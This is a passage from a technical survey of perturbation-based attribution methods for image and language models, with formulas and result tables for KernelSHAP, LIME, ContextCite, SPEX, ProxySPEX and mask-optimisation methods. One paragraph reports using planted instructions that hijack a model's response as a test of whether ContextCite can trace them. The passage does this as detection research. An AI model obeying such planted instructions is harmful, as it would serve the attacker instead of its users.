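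On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trained explainer processed 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, compared with about 1,090 minutes for KernelSHAP. Training took 146 minutes, so the explainer saves time overall only when there are more than about 135 images to explain. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, training took 694 minutes and the threshold was about 1,530 images.

Computing true Shapley values for images was infeasible, so Jethani and colleagues compared rankings by removing or restoring the top-scoring patches and tracking accuracy. The fairest comparison is with KernelSHAP using the same masked outputs. On Imagenette, average accuracy when removing patches was 0.51 for FastSHAP and 0.61 for KernelSHAP, where lower is better. When restoring patches, it was 0.79 for FastSHAP and 0.82 for KernelSHAP, where higher is better. KernelSHAP's default settings probably used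 too few masks for 196 patches, so some of FastSHAP's lead in the removal test may reflect noise in KernelSHAP's scores. FastSHAP's image scores don't have to satisfy completeness, because Jethani and colleagues left out the correction for images.

ViT Shapley, the method of Covert, Kim and Lee, applies the same idea to vision transformers and does enforce completeness. It blocks attention to the hidden patches and, if the classifier never saw masked images in training, uses a copy fine-tuned on them. The explainer is itself a vision transformer, which starts from an already trained model. They prove a bound on its error:

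average distance from the true Shapley values ≤ √(2H(L − L*))

L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), which is about 5.85 for 196 patches. If L were 0.0001 above L*, the average distance would be at most 0.034. But L* is above zero, since no set of scores fits every masked output, and nobody can compute it for a large image model. The bound therefore justifies the training method, but an analyst can't use it to work out how accurate a particular explainer is.

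An average is also a poor guide to a single unusual input, which may be the one that matters most in an audit. For such inputs, it's safer to run KernelSHAP with many masks and compare the results.

### Two cues that replace or need each other

Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 based on two cues. One version outputs 1 if either cue is present, and the other outputs 1 only if both are.

| Score | Either cue is enough | Both cues needed |
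|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

When either cue is enough, as in the "1 OR 1" example, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. When both cues are necessary, removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although adding both cues raises the output by 1 in each case.

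The Shapley value averages each cue's contribution over the two orders in which the cues can be added. The first cue added gets the credit if either is enough, and the second gets it if the model needs both, so each cue scores 1/2 in both cases. Redundant cues therefore get credit, but their scores are the same as those of cues that only work together. RISE's difference of means also gives each cue 1/2 in both cases.

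An analyst can tell the cases apart by computing both kinds of score, or by computing the interaction v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which is −1 when either cue alone is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

### Probability or log-odds

Cues can also look redundant because the output is a probability. A classifier typically adds up evidence and converts the total to a probability in its last step. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), undo this conversion. In an example from Delaunay (2026), *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removing a word lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 from log-odds of 0.85 would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30.

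This is *saturation*, where the output is so close to its limit that removing one unit hardly changes it. Using log-odds as the value function removes the saturation caused by the final conversion to a probability, but not redundancy that arises earlier in the model. If removing one of two words leaves the evidence unchanged, leave-one-out gives that word a score of zero in both probability and log-odds.

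Delaunay tested how much the scale matters on small language models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. These models suit the experiment because their outputs are often saturated and one explanation takes less than a minute on the faster models. Delaunay compared leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP on probabilities and KernelSHAP on log-odds, treating each word as a unit and masking it by deletion. The log-odds version reuses the same masked outputs, so it needs no extra runs. Because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, Delaunay limited probabilities to between 0.0001 and 0.9999.

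One example is an invented note about an emergency patient with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech", both signs of a stroke. The model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care. These were the highest-scoring words:

| Method | Top five words |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | minutes, droop, glasses, arrived, insistence |
| LIME | droop, slurred, sudden, speech, ambulance |
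| KernelSHAP | slurred, ambulance, sudden, emergency, droop |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | droop, slurred, sudden, ambulance, emergency |

No single deletion changed the probability by more than 0.008, so leave-one-out ranked filler words highly, such as "glasses", which comes from a remark that the patient wears them for reading. KernelSHAP found more of the symptoms, and LIME has the most symptom words in its top five. KernelSHAP on probabilities puts "ambulance" second, contrary to Delaunay's statement that all the methods based on many masks rank "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" first. The model may really have relied on "ambulance", however.

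### The comparison on 100 inputs

To compare the methods more systematically, Delaunay explained predictions for 60 pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether one follows from the other, and 40 emergency notes, using 512 masks each. The test deletes the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averages the fall in the probability of the model's answer. A larger fall suggests that the ranking is more faithful to the model. These are the results for Tev1-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters:

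| Task | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.195 |
| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.497 | 0.156 |
| Emergency notes, three options | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.446 | 0.056 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 | 0.445 | 0.052 |

In all four rows, leave-one-out did better than only the random ranking. LIME did slightly better than KernelSHAP on probabilities in every row, so the Shapley axioms gave no advantage on this measure. When Delaunay deleted the words one by one until none remained, KernelSHAP did better than LIME in three of the four rows.

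Across six models, it made almost no difference whether KernelSHAP used probabilities or log-odds. The probability version was ahead by 0.001 to 0.014 when Delaunay measured the fall in probability, and the log-odds version was ahead by about 1% when he measured the fall in log-odds. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the log-odds version did clearly worse on the yes/no questions about sentence pairs, where the outputs were less saturated. Delaunay attributes this to masked texts with probabilities near zero, whose log-odds are large negative numbers that can dominate the regression.

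None of these explanations is very precise. On ten inputs, KernelSHAP's rankings from 512 and 1,024 masks had a correlation of 0.84 for questions with several options, compared with 0.67 between 128 and 1,024 masks. The linear surrogate also fitted poorly, typically explaining about 3% of the variation in probability and 33% of the variation in log-odds on the yes/no questions about sentence pairs. The rankings identified influential words, but the scores would have poorly predicted the model's output for a given set of words.

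Leave-one-out was the least faithful to the model, but it agreed most with people. For the sentence pairs with three options, 59.1% of its top words were words that people had highlighted, compared with 57.5% for LIME and 56.5% for both versions of KernelSHAP. The gap was wider on the yes/no questions, where leave-one-out scored 58.3% and KernelSHAP on probabilities scored 52.7%. Leave-one-out also selected the most words from the relevant clinical sentences in the emergency notes.

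### Rules with a known answer

With ordinary text, nobody knows which words the model really used. Delaunay therefore also gave the models explicit rules, such as to classify a note as an emergency if it contains the code word "saffron", and planted the word in a note about a minor complaint. Other rules named two or three code words and required any one of them, or both of two. Delaunay explained only cases in which the model followed the rule, pooled over six models. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were code words:

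| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Either of two | 0.640 | 0.744 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| Any of three | 0.663 | 0.494 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| Both of two | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

KernelSHAP handled redundant code words well on either scale, but LIME did not, probably because of how it weights masks. If any one of three code words is enough, the output changes only when a mask hides all three, and LIME gives such masks little weight. KernelSHAP samples many masks that keep only a few words, and in those masks a single code word can change the answer.

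The scale did affect the results for interactions. Delaunay took the five top-ranked words, ran the model on all 32 masks of those words, and checked whether the strongest interactions had the right words and the right sign. Log-odds raised the success rate from 87.7% to 97.5% with two redundant code words, and from 82.5% to 96.3% with three. When the rule required both words, log-odds lowered the rate from 100% to 91.1%, because most masks then give a probability near zero, where a meaningless change from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as 2.3 on the log-odds scale. These percentages come from about 80 evaluations per rule, but the evaluations used only 14, 9 and 24 different notes, respectively.

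Delaunay suggests first running the model on four masks of the two suspected words to find the sign of their interaction, which gave the right sign in at least 98% of cases. The analyst can then use log-odds if the words are redundant and probabilities if they only work together. It's not clear how widely this advice applies. On Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model restricted to a one-token answer, log-odds gave no advantage for redundant words, even though the outputs were just as saturated.

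## Using sparsity to explain inputs with hundreds or thousands of units

KernelSHAP can need more than 100,000 masks for an image of 196 patches, and a language-model prompt may contain thousands of words. Methods for inputs of this size usually assume *sparsity*, meaning that only a few units, or a few combinations of units, have much effect on the output. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

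Without further assumptions, the analyst needs at least d + 1 masks to determine the d scores and the intercept of a linear surrogate. If most of the scores are zero, far fewer masks can be enough.

### Ten sentences, two of which matter

Suppose a language model answers a question about a ten-sentence article. Without the article, the log-odds of its answer are −3. Sentence 3 adds 4, sentence 7 adds 2, and the other eight add nothing, so the log-odds with the whole article are 3 (a probability of 0.95). The analyst knows none of this and runs the model on six masks:

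| Sentences kept | Log-odds of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 7, 9 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 | 1 |
| 5, 6, 7, 9, 10 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8, 10 | −1 |
| 2, 4, 5, 8, 9 | −3 |

With eleven unknowns and only six outputs, infinitely many sets of scores fit the table. But if at most two sentences matter, only one set does. A single sentence can't produce four different outputs, and of the 45 possible pairs, only sentences 3 and 7 fit all six rows.

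Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten sentences out of 1,000. *LASSO* regression avoids the search by finding the scores that minimise

(1 / 2N) Σ [v(zₙ) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ zₙᵢ]² + λ Σ |φᵢ|

for N masks. The last term penalises scores in proportion to their size, so a unit that barely improves the fit gets a score of exactly zero. The squared penalty described for LIME shrinks scores but rarely makes them zero. LASSO also shrinks the large scores. With λ = 0.01, many masks and a 1/2 chance of keeping each unit, it moves every score about 0.04 closer to zero. It usually needs more masks than an exhaustive search would, but it runs in seconds.

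### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses LASSO to find which sentences of a supplied text led a language model to make a statement. The model first writes its response with the whole text available. The analyst then deletes each sentence with probability 1/2 and computes the probability the model gives the original response, without generating a new one. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, the analyst fits LASSO to the log-odds of these probabilities and uses the weights as the sentences' scores.

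They tested it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini:

| Dataset | Task | Average number of sentences | Most sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | Summarise a news article | 32 | 172 |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several documents | 42 | 94 |
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from a Wikipedia article | 166 | 872 |

With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. The main test removed the one, three or five top-scoring sentences and measured how much the statement's log-probability fell. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most influential sentence, but it needs a model run for every sentence. ContextCite also found sentences with more influence than those KernelSHAP found, especially with few masks.

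A small number of masks can be enough because the number required grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. If k stays the same, going from 100 sentences to 1,000 requires about 50% more masks, whereas ordinary regression would need ten times as many. In one example, 32 masks were enough for 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the outputs formed four clusters, as in the invented article.

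To check for sparsity, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and counted how many removals changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Usually only a few did, even in long texts. This count misses any fact that the text states twice, because removing either copy has little effect. They also measured the surrogate's root mean squared error on masks that they hadn't used for fitting, and found that LASSO needed fewer masks than ordinary least squares to give an accurate surrogate.

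In another test, the text contained planted instructions that hijacked the model's response, so the correct attribution was known. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time. The tests on Phi-3-mini were small, with 20 handwritten attacks and 22 optimised ones. A single sentence that controls the whole response is also the easiest case for a method that assumes sparsity.

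### Checking the surrogate on held-out masks

An analyst can test the assumption by setting aside some masks, fitting the surrogate to the rest, and predicting the outputs on the masks set aside. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ (v − v̂)² / Σ (v − v̄)²

where v is the model's output on a held-out mask, v̂ is the surrogate's prediction and v̄ is the average output. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest a rank correlation instead, which checks the order of the outputs but not their size. Ten held-out masks are too few for this, since unrelated rankings of ten items often have a correlation of 0.3 or more. With 100 masks, that would be very rare.

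One reason R² can be low is that many units each matter a little. Suppose 100 sentences each add 0.05 to the log-odds, for a total of 5. LASSO with λ = 0.01 shrinks each score to about 0.01, so the scores add up to only 1 and R² is about 0.36. A smaller λ would raise R², but the analyst would then need more masks.

Redundancy is harder to fix. Suppose m sentences state the same fact, and the model answers correctly if at least one of them remains. With random masks, the best linear surrogate explains m / (2ᵐ − 1) of the variation, which is 67% for two copies, 43% for three and 16% for five. A random mask removes all five copies with probability 1/32, so an analyst with 32 masks has a 36% chance of never seeing the answer change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect their linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information.

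Scores for smaller units can also be less accurate. With single words as units on DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic, the scores predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs less well than sentence scores had on the other datasets. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

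If R² is low, the analyst can double the number of masks and fit again. A clear improvement means there were too few masks. If R² hardly changes, the surrogate probably lacks terms for combinations of units.

A high R² shows only that the surrogate is accurate for texts with about half their words missing, because almost every random mask of a 1,000-word text hides between 450 and 550 words. The surrogate may still be wrong about the effect of removing one word from the complete text. It also learns any distortion the masks cause, and R² doesn't detect this because the held-out outputs contain the same distortion.

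### The Fourier expansion of a value function

A surrogate can include terms for combinations of units, but 1,000 units have 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and 8 trillion groups of five. LASSO can't list them all. The methods that find the important ones use a *Fourier expansion*, which writes the value function as a sum of terms, one for each set T of units:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of units in T that the mask keeps)

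Each term has a plus sign if the mask keeps an even number of its units and a minus sign if it keeps an odd number. The coefficient F(T) is the average of v(S) times this sign over all masks S.

Take a model that outputs 1 if two units are both present and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four masks gives a nonzero output, so every coefficient is 1/4 or −1/4:

| Term | Coefficient | Neither kept | Only first | Only second | Both kept |
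|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| First unit | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second unit | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Pair | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Sum** | | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

Multiplying a coefficient by −2 once for each unit in its term gives a more familiar score. Each single unit then gets 1/2, its average effect when the other unit is kept or hidden at random. The pair gets 1, the usual interaction score when a model needs both units.

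The squares of the coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the output over all masks. Here the variance is 3/16 and the pair term contributes 1/16, so a surrogate without that term explains two thirds of the variance.

An expansion is sparse if a few coefficients account for most of the variance. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that most interactions in language models are close to zero and only a small fraction are large. But the number of coefficients rises quickly with the number of units that interact. If the model responds only when five words are all present, the expansion has 32 coefficients of magnitude 1/32 instead of one large coefficient.

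### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, choose masks so that a decoding algorithm can identify the large coefficients without going through all the candidates. Three units are enough to illustrate the idea. Let one switch control unit A and another control unit B, and keep unit C when exactly one switch is on:

| Switches on | Units kept | Units kept after flipping C |
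|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | C |
| First | A, C | A |
| Second | B, C | B |
| Both | A, B | A, B, C |

In the middle column, the term for C and the term for the pair A and B have the same sign in every row, so the four outputs determine only the sum of their two coefficients. The last column makes it possible to separate them, because flipping C reverses the sign of any term that contains C. If only one of the two coefficients is large, it belongs to C when the flip changes the sign of the sum, and to the pair when the sign stays the same.

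SPEX does this on a larger scale:

1. It assigns each unit a random selection of b switches and keeps the unit when an odd number of them are on. This gives 2ᵇ masks, and the outputs give 2ᵇ sums of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the masks with different groups of units flipped. Each repetition reveals whether the large term in a sum contains an odd or an even number of the flipped units.
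3. It decodes these answers to find the term. Flipping one unit at a time would take as many repetitions as there are units. SPEX takes its groups from a *BCH code*, a type of error-correcting code used in digital communications, and needs only about t log₂ n groups to identify a term of up to t units out of n.
4. It subtracts the identified term from every sum that contains it. This may leave another sum with only one large coefficient, so the search continues until it finds no more terms.

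SPEX uses the decoder to work out which few units belong to a term, much as a communications system uses it to work out which few bits of a message were corrupted. The decoder can tolerate wrong answers, which occur when small coefficients interfere, as long as the number of wrong answers plus the number of units in the term is at most t. With t = 5, SPEX can identify a two-unit term even if three answers are wrong.

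Kang and colleagues use eight switches and assign them to units in three independent ways, so two large coefficients that fall in the same sum under one assignment will probably fall in different sums under another. An input of 1,000 units needs 55 flipped versions plus the original, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. An input of 100 units needs 31,488 runs, so the number of runs grows slowly with length but is already high for short inputs.

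### How well SPEX predicts masked outputs

They compared SPEX with methods that score units singly, using 10,000 held-out masks per input. The classifier for film reviews was DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions. "Banzhaf" in the table is a regression that estimates each unit's average effect over all masks, the same quantity as RISE's difference of means when half the units are hidden. The figures are R²:

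| Input | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX scores highest in every row, although for the longest reviews the single-unit scores explain most of what SPEX explains. On DROP, SPEX leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. KernelSHAP's negative values arise partly because the test uses masks that hide about half the units, while KernelSHAP gives most weight to masks that hide almost none or almost all of them.

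Listing all the combinations can work slightly better than SPEX when it is feasible. On HotpotQA texts with 16 to 31 sentences, a regression with every pair and triple reached 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when the list would be too long.

One of their examples shows why combinations can be useful. They gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction between them and the words "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost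 zero. This supports the explanation, but a better test would also replace four other words, because changing any four words might reduce failures by making the puzzle less familiar.

Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions on HotpotQA with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than other interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotations list the sentences without showing how they relate, so they can't fully test whether the model combines them in the way SPEX describes.

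### ProxySPEX

Many language models are too expensive to run tens of thousands of times. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by also using the fact that when a combination of units has a large coefficient, the smaller combinations inside it usually do too.

They measured this on 20 examples from sentiment classification and image captioning. For each large coefficient, they removed one unit from the term and checked whether the coefficient of the remaining combination was also among the largest. On average, it was more than 80% of the time. They used coefficients from SPEX, run until R² exceeded 0.9, so the result may not hold for inputs on which SPEX does badly. Some of the regularity also comes from the Fourier expansion itself. In the example of two units that must both be present, each unit's coefficient is as large as the pair's, and the same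 is true of any larger group whose members must all be present.

ProxySPEX replaces the special masks with random ones and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. These are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. A decision tree splits on one unit, then on another within each branch, so it easily finds a pair of units if one of them has an effect alone.

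The trees can be converted exactly into Fourier coefficients. At each split, the method takes half the sum of the two branches for the terms without the splitting unit and half their difference, hidden minus kept, for the terms with it. Take a tree for two units that must both be present:

- If the first unit is hidden, the tree outputs 0.
- If the first unit is kept, the output depends on the second. That branch has the constant (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 and the coefficient (0 − 1)/2 = −1/2 for the second unit.
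- Combining the two branches gives a constant of 1/4, −1/4 for each single unit, and 1/4 for the pair.

These are the same four coefficients as before. In practice, Butler and colleagues keep only the largest coefficients, and they found that about 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full set. They can then refit those coefficients to the original outputs.

ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to reach the same R². It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets with 60 to 512 units per input, ProxySPEX's R² on 1,000 held-out masks was about 15% to 25% higher than LASSO's. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped.

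The experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks. For 80 sentences, this is about 1,000 to 4,000 runs, and for 400 words it is about 6,900 to 27,700. LASSO with a few hundred masks or fewer is therefore a sensible first step. If the held-out R² is too low and stops rising, the analyst can reuse those masks for ProxySPEX and add more. SPEX would require a new set of masks.

The trees work poorly when a combination of units matters but its parts do not. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two units is present. Neither unit has any effect on average, so splitting on either one first does not improve the trees' predictions, although the pair's coefficient is −1/2. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by simulating a function with ten random groups of five units and no smaller terms. The trees predicted it badly even though it was very sparse.

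### Improvements and alternatives in 2026

A more basic problem is that ProxySPEX computes the coefficients of the trees, which may differ from those of the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this with ProxySHAP in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. ProxySHAP computes interaction scores directly from the trees, then uses the trees' errors on the masked outputs to estimate a correction. It was more accurate than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and it ran on inputs with more than 1,000 units.

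The correction can increase the error when its estimate is too noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 units, or when the number of masks is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and k is the largest number of units in an interaction. For triples among 500 words, that means far more than 250,000 masks. For CLIP, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. The researchers could compute exact interactions by brute force only for inputs of up to 25 units. Their larger tests with known answers used tree models, graph networks and artificial functions, so these tests provide less evidence about long prompts.

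In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) use the Fourier expansion to improve estimates of ordinary Shapley values. They prove that only terms with an odd number of units affect these values. This also explains why paired masks help. Replacing a mask with its complement reverses the sign of the odd terms but not the even ones, so the difference between the two outputs contains only the odd terms.

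OddSHAP uses ProxySPEX to choose the important odd terms and then estimates them by regression. With about 100 masks per unit, it had the best average rank among 11 methods on eight datasets. On a table with 101 columns, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 5.3 for the trees alone. Its advantage was less consistent on small inputs. On the 14-word texts and 16-unit images, another method that corrects the trees' errors was slightly more accurate.

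Modeling interactions may also be unnecessary if the goal is only to find the most important units. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads that a Llama model needs for mathematics, treating each head as a unit. A linear method with 300 runs did about as well as ProxySPEX with 500, even though it searched 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX searched only 96. ProxySPEX might have done better with more runs, since its authors had used ten times as many for a similar task.

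*CUBE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) estimates all pairwise interactions from a balanced set of masks without assuming sparsity, which makes it an option for an analyst who doubts that the interactions are sparse. Single-unit effects cancel out exactly, and a formula gives the expected error from the interactions that don't cancel, which include other pairs as well as larger groups. The method needs more than twice as many masks as units. Kim, Choi and colleagues tested it on artificial functions and on models for tabular data. On the tabular models, a regression with every pair was more accurate on average than CUBE at the largest numbers of masks.

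## Searching for a single small mask

An analyst can look for one small region that determines the prediction instead of scoring every unit. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two such regions. The *smallest sufficient region* is the smallest part of an image that allows a confident classification on its own. I call the mask that shows only this region a keeping mask. The *smallest destroying region* is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. I call the mask that hides it a destroying mask.

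The two regions can be quite different. Suppose a photograph shows two seals. One classifier recognises "seal" if it can see either animal, and another needs to see both:

| Rule | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest destroying region |
|---|---|---|
| Either seal is enough | Left seal, or right seal | Both seals |
| Both seals needed | Both seals | Left seal, or right seal |

The masks therefore distinguish the two rules, which Shapley values alone can't do. But when either seal is enough, there are two equally small keeping masks, and a search normally returns only one. Someone who sees only the left seal highlighted may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the right one.

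Dabkowski and Gal show a real photograph of this kind. The sufficient region contained part of one seal, including its whiskers, and the classifier was still more than 90% confident when given only that region. The destroying region was much larger. They recommend searching for a region that is both sufficient and destroying. In the example, both rules then give the pair of seals, so the result is no longer arbitrary, but it also no longer differs between the rules.

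### The objective

There are too many possible masks to try them all. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) lets each mask value lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that a pixel can be partly hidden, and improves the mask step by step with gradient descent. This requires the model's gradients, whereas LIME and RISE need only its outputs.

Let f(m) be the probability of the class after applying mask m. The destroying mask minimises

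λ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + f(m)

and the keeping mask minimises

λ Σ mᵢ − f(m)

The weight λ sets the penalty for a larger region. If λ is 0.0001, hiding one more unit is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than 0.0001.

### Masks that fool the model

These formulas allow a mask to work without removing evidence. Because the mask has one value per pixel, the optimiser can draw a pattern that disrupts the network's prediction. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks added swirls along the rim of a cup. Another put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it was supposed to delete. Dabkowski and Gal show a barely visible mask that stops a classifier from recognising a tabby cat.

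A mask that keeps only part of an image can also create evidence for a class the image doesn't show. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) started from a blank image and used an optimiser to reveal parts of a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. The optimiser found a mask that made the network classify the result as a limousine.

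To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi add a smoothness penalty and small random shifts to the destroying objective:

λ₁ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ Σ |∇mᵢ|³ + average of f(m) over the shifts

Here ∇mᵢ is the difference between neighbouring mask values. Because this difference is cubed, an abrupt change from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while the same change in four equal steps adds only 0.06. The shifts move the image by a few pixels relative to the mask, so a pattern that works only in one exact position no longer helps. The mask has 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs. The search starts from a circle in the centre of the image and takes 300 steps.

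They tested the masks on 5,000 photographs after simplifying each mask to an on-off shape. These shapes quickly lowered the class probability whether the hidden area was blurred, filled with one colour or filled with noise, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks usually don't depend on a fine pattern. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask surprisingly hid a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Hiding each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more.

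### What smoothing costs

A smooth, coarse mask can't separate a thin object from whatever lies next to it. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method did poorly on very small objects. Wagner and colleagues point out that fine structures, such as tiny haemorrhages, can determine a medical diagnosis.

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off on 500 ImageNet photographs. Its score was the number of edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edges in the original. Smooth masks scored almost zero, while masks without smoothing scored extremely high. One unsmoothed mask produced an artificial barn. But the smooth masks kept a lot of detail that the classifier didn't need.

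Their alternative, ShearletX, describes the image as a sum of elongated patterns of different sizes, positions and angles, and masks those patterns instead of pixels. It could keep a harp in the image while removing the child playing it. It added slightly more false edges than smooth masks and took about five times as long.

Wagner and colleagues keep a separate mask value for every pixel and colour channel, but allow a neuron to activate on the masked image only if it also activated on the original, and no more strongly. With this rule, the optimiser could no longer find a mask that made the network classify the agama image as a limousine.

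### Fixing the area

The two penalty weights cause another problem. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that class score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. Their method, Extremal Perturbations, fixes the area instead. For a given share a of the image, it finds the smooth mask of that area with the highest class score:

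mₐ = the smooth mask of area a that maximises f(m)

Here f is the class score before it is converted to a probability. The search runs separately for mask areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The explanation is the smallest of these masks whose score is at least as high as that of the full image.

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a target list. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. This also discourages faint patterns, because it pushes every value towards 0 or 1. It wouldn't prevent a pattern of sharp dots, so the method still needs smoothing. Ordinary smoothing would average a small peak away, so Fong and colleagues take a maximum:

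m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here m̄ is the mask before smoothing, and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off gradually. A pixel that was fully visible before smoothing therefore stays fully visible.

Each area takes 1,600 steps, so the six areas together take 9,600. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rose consistently with area until it matched the full image's score. In one photograph of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole, so a mask that keeps only part of an image can exaggerate the evidence as well as preserve it.

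The search tries only six mask areas, and gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best mask for each one. A smaller mask might therefore achieve the same score, although Fong and colleagues say that none could.

### DiffMask for text

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, developed a similar method for text called DiffMask. It keeps as few tokens as possible while limiting how much the output may change:

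minimise the number of kept tokens, subject to D(y, ŷ) ≤ margin

D measures the difference between the model's output y on the full text and its output ŷ on the masked text. DiffMask replaces the hidden tokens with a learned vector. This vector is trained to help preserve the output, so it may not be neutral. To search with gradients, DiffMask uses random gates that can take values between 0 and 1 but are often exactly 0. A gate of 0 removes its token completely.

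On short texts, researchers can check whether such a search finds the smallest possible mask. De Cao and colleagues did this for a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words, optimising a separate mask for each sentence. The search found an optimal mask for 33% of sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, a standard way to train with random choices.

But even the true smallest mask can be misleading. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a sequence contains more of one digit than another, such as more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, a single 8 is enough to preserve it, so an exact search keeps one 8 and hides everything else. But the network was over 99% accurate, so it must have counted both digits. The researchers call this error *hindsight bias*, where a token the model used is treated as unimportant because the answer can be preserved without it.

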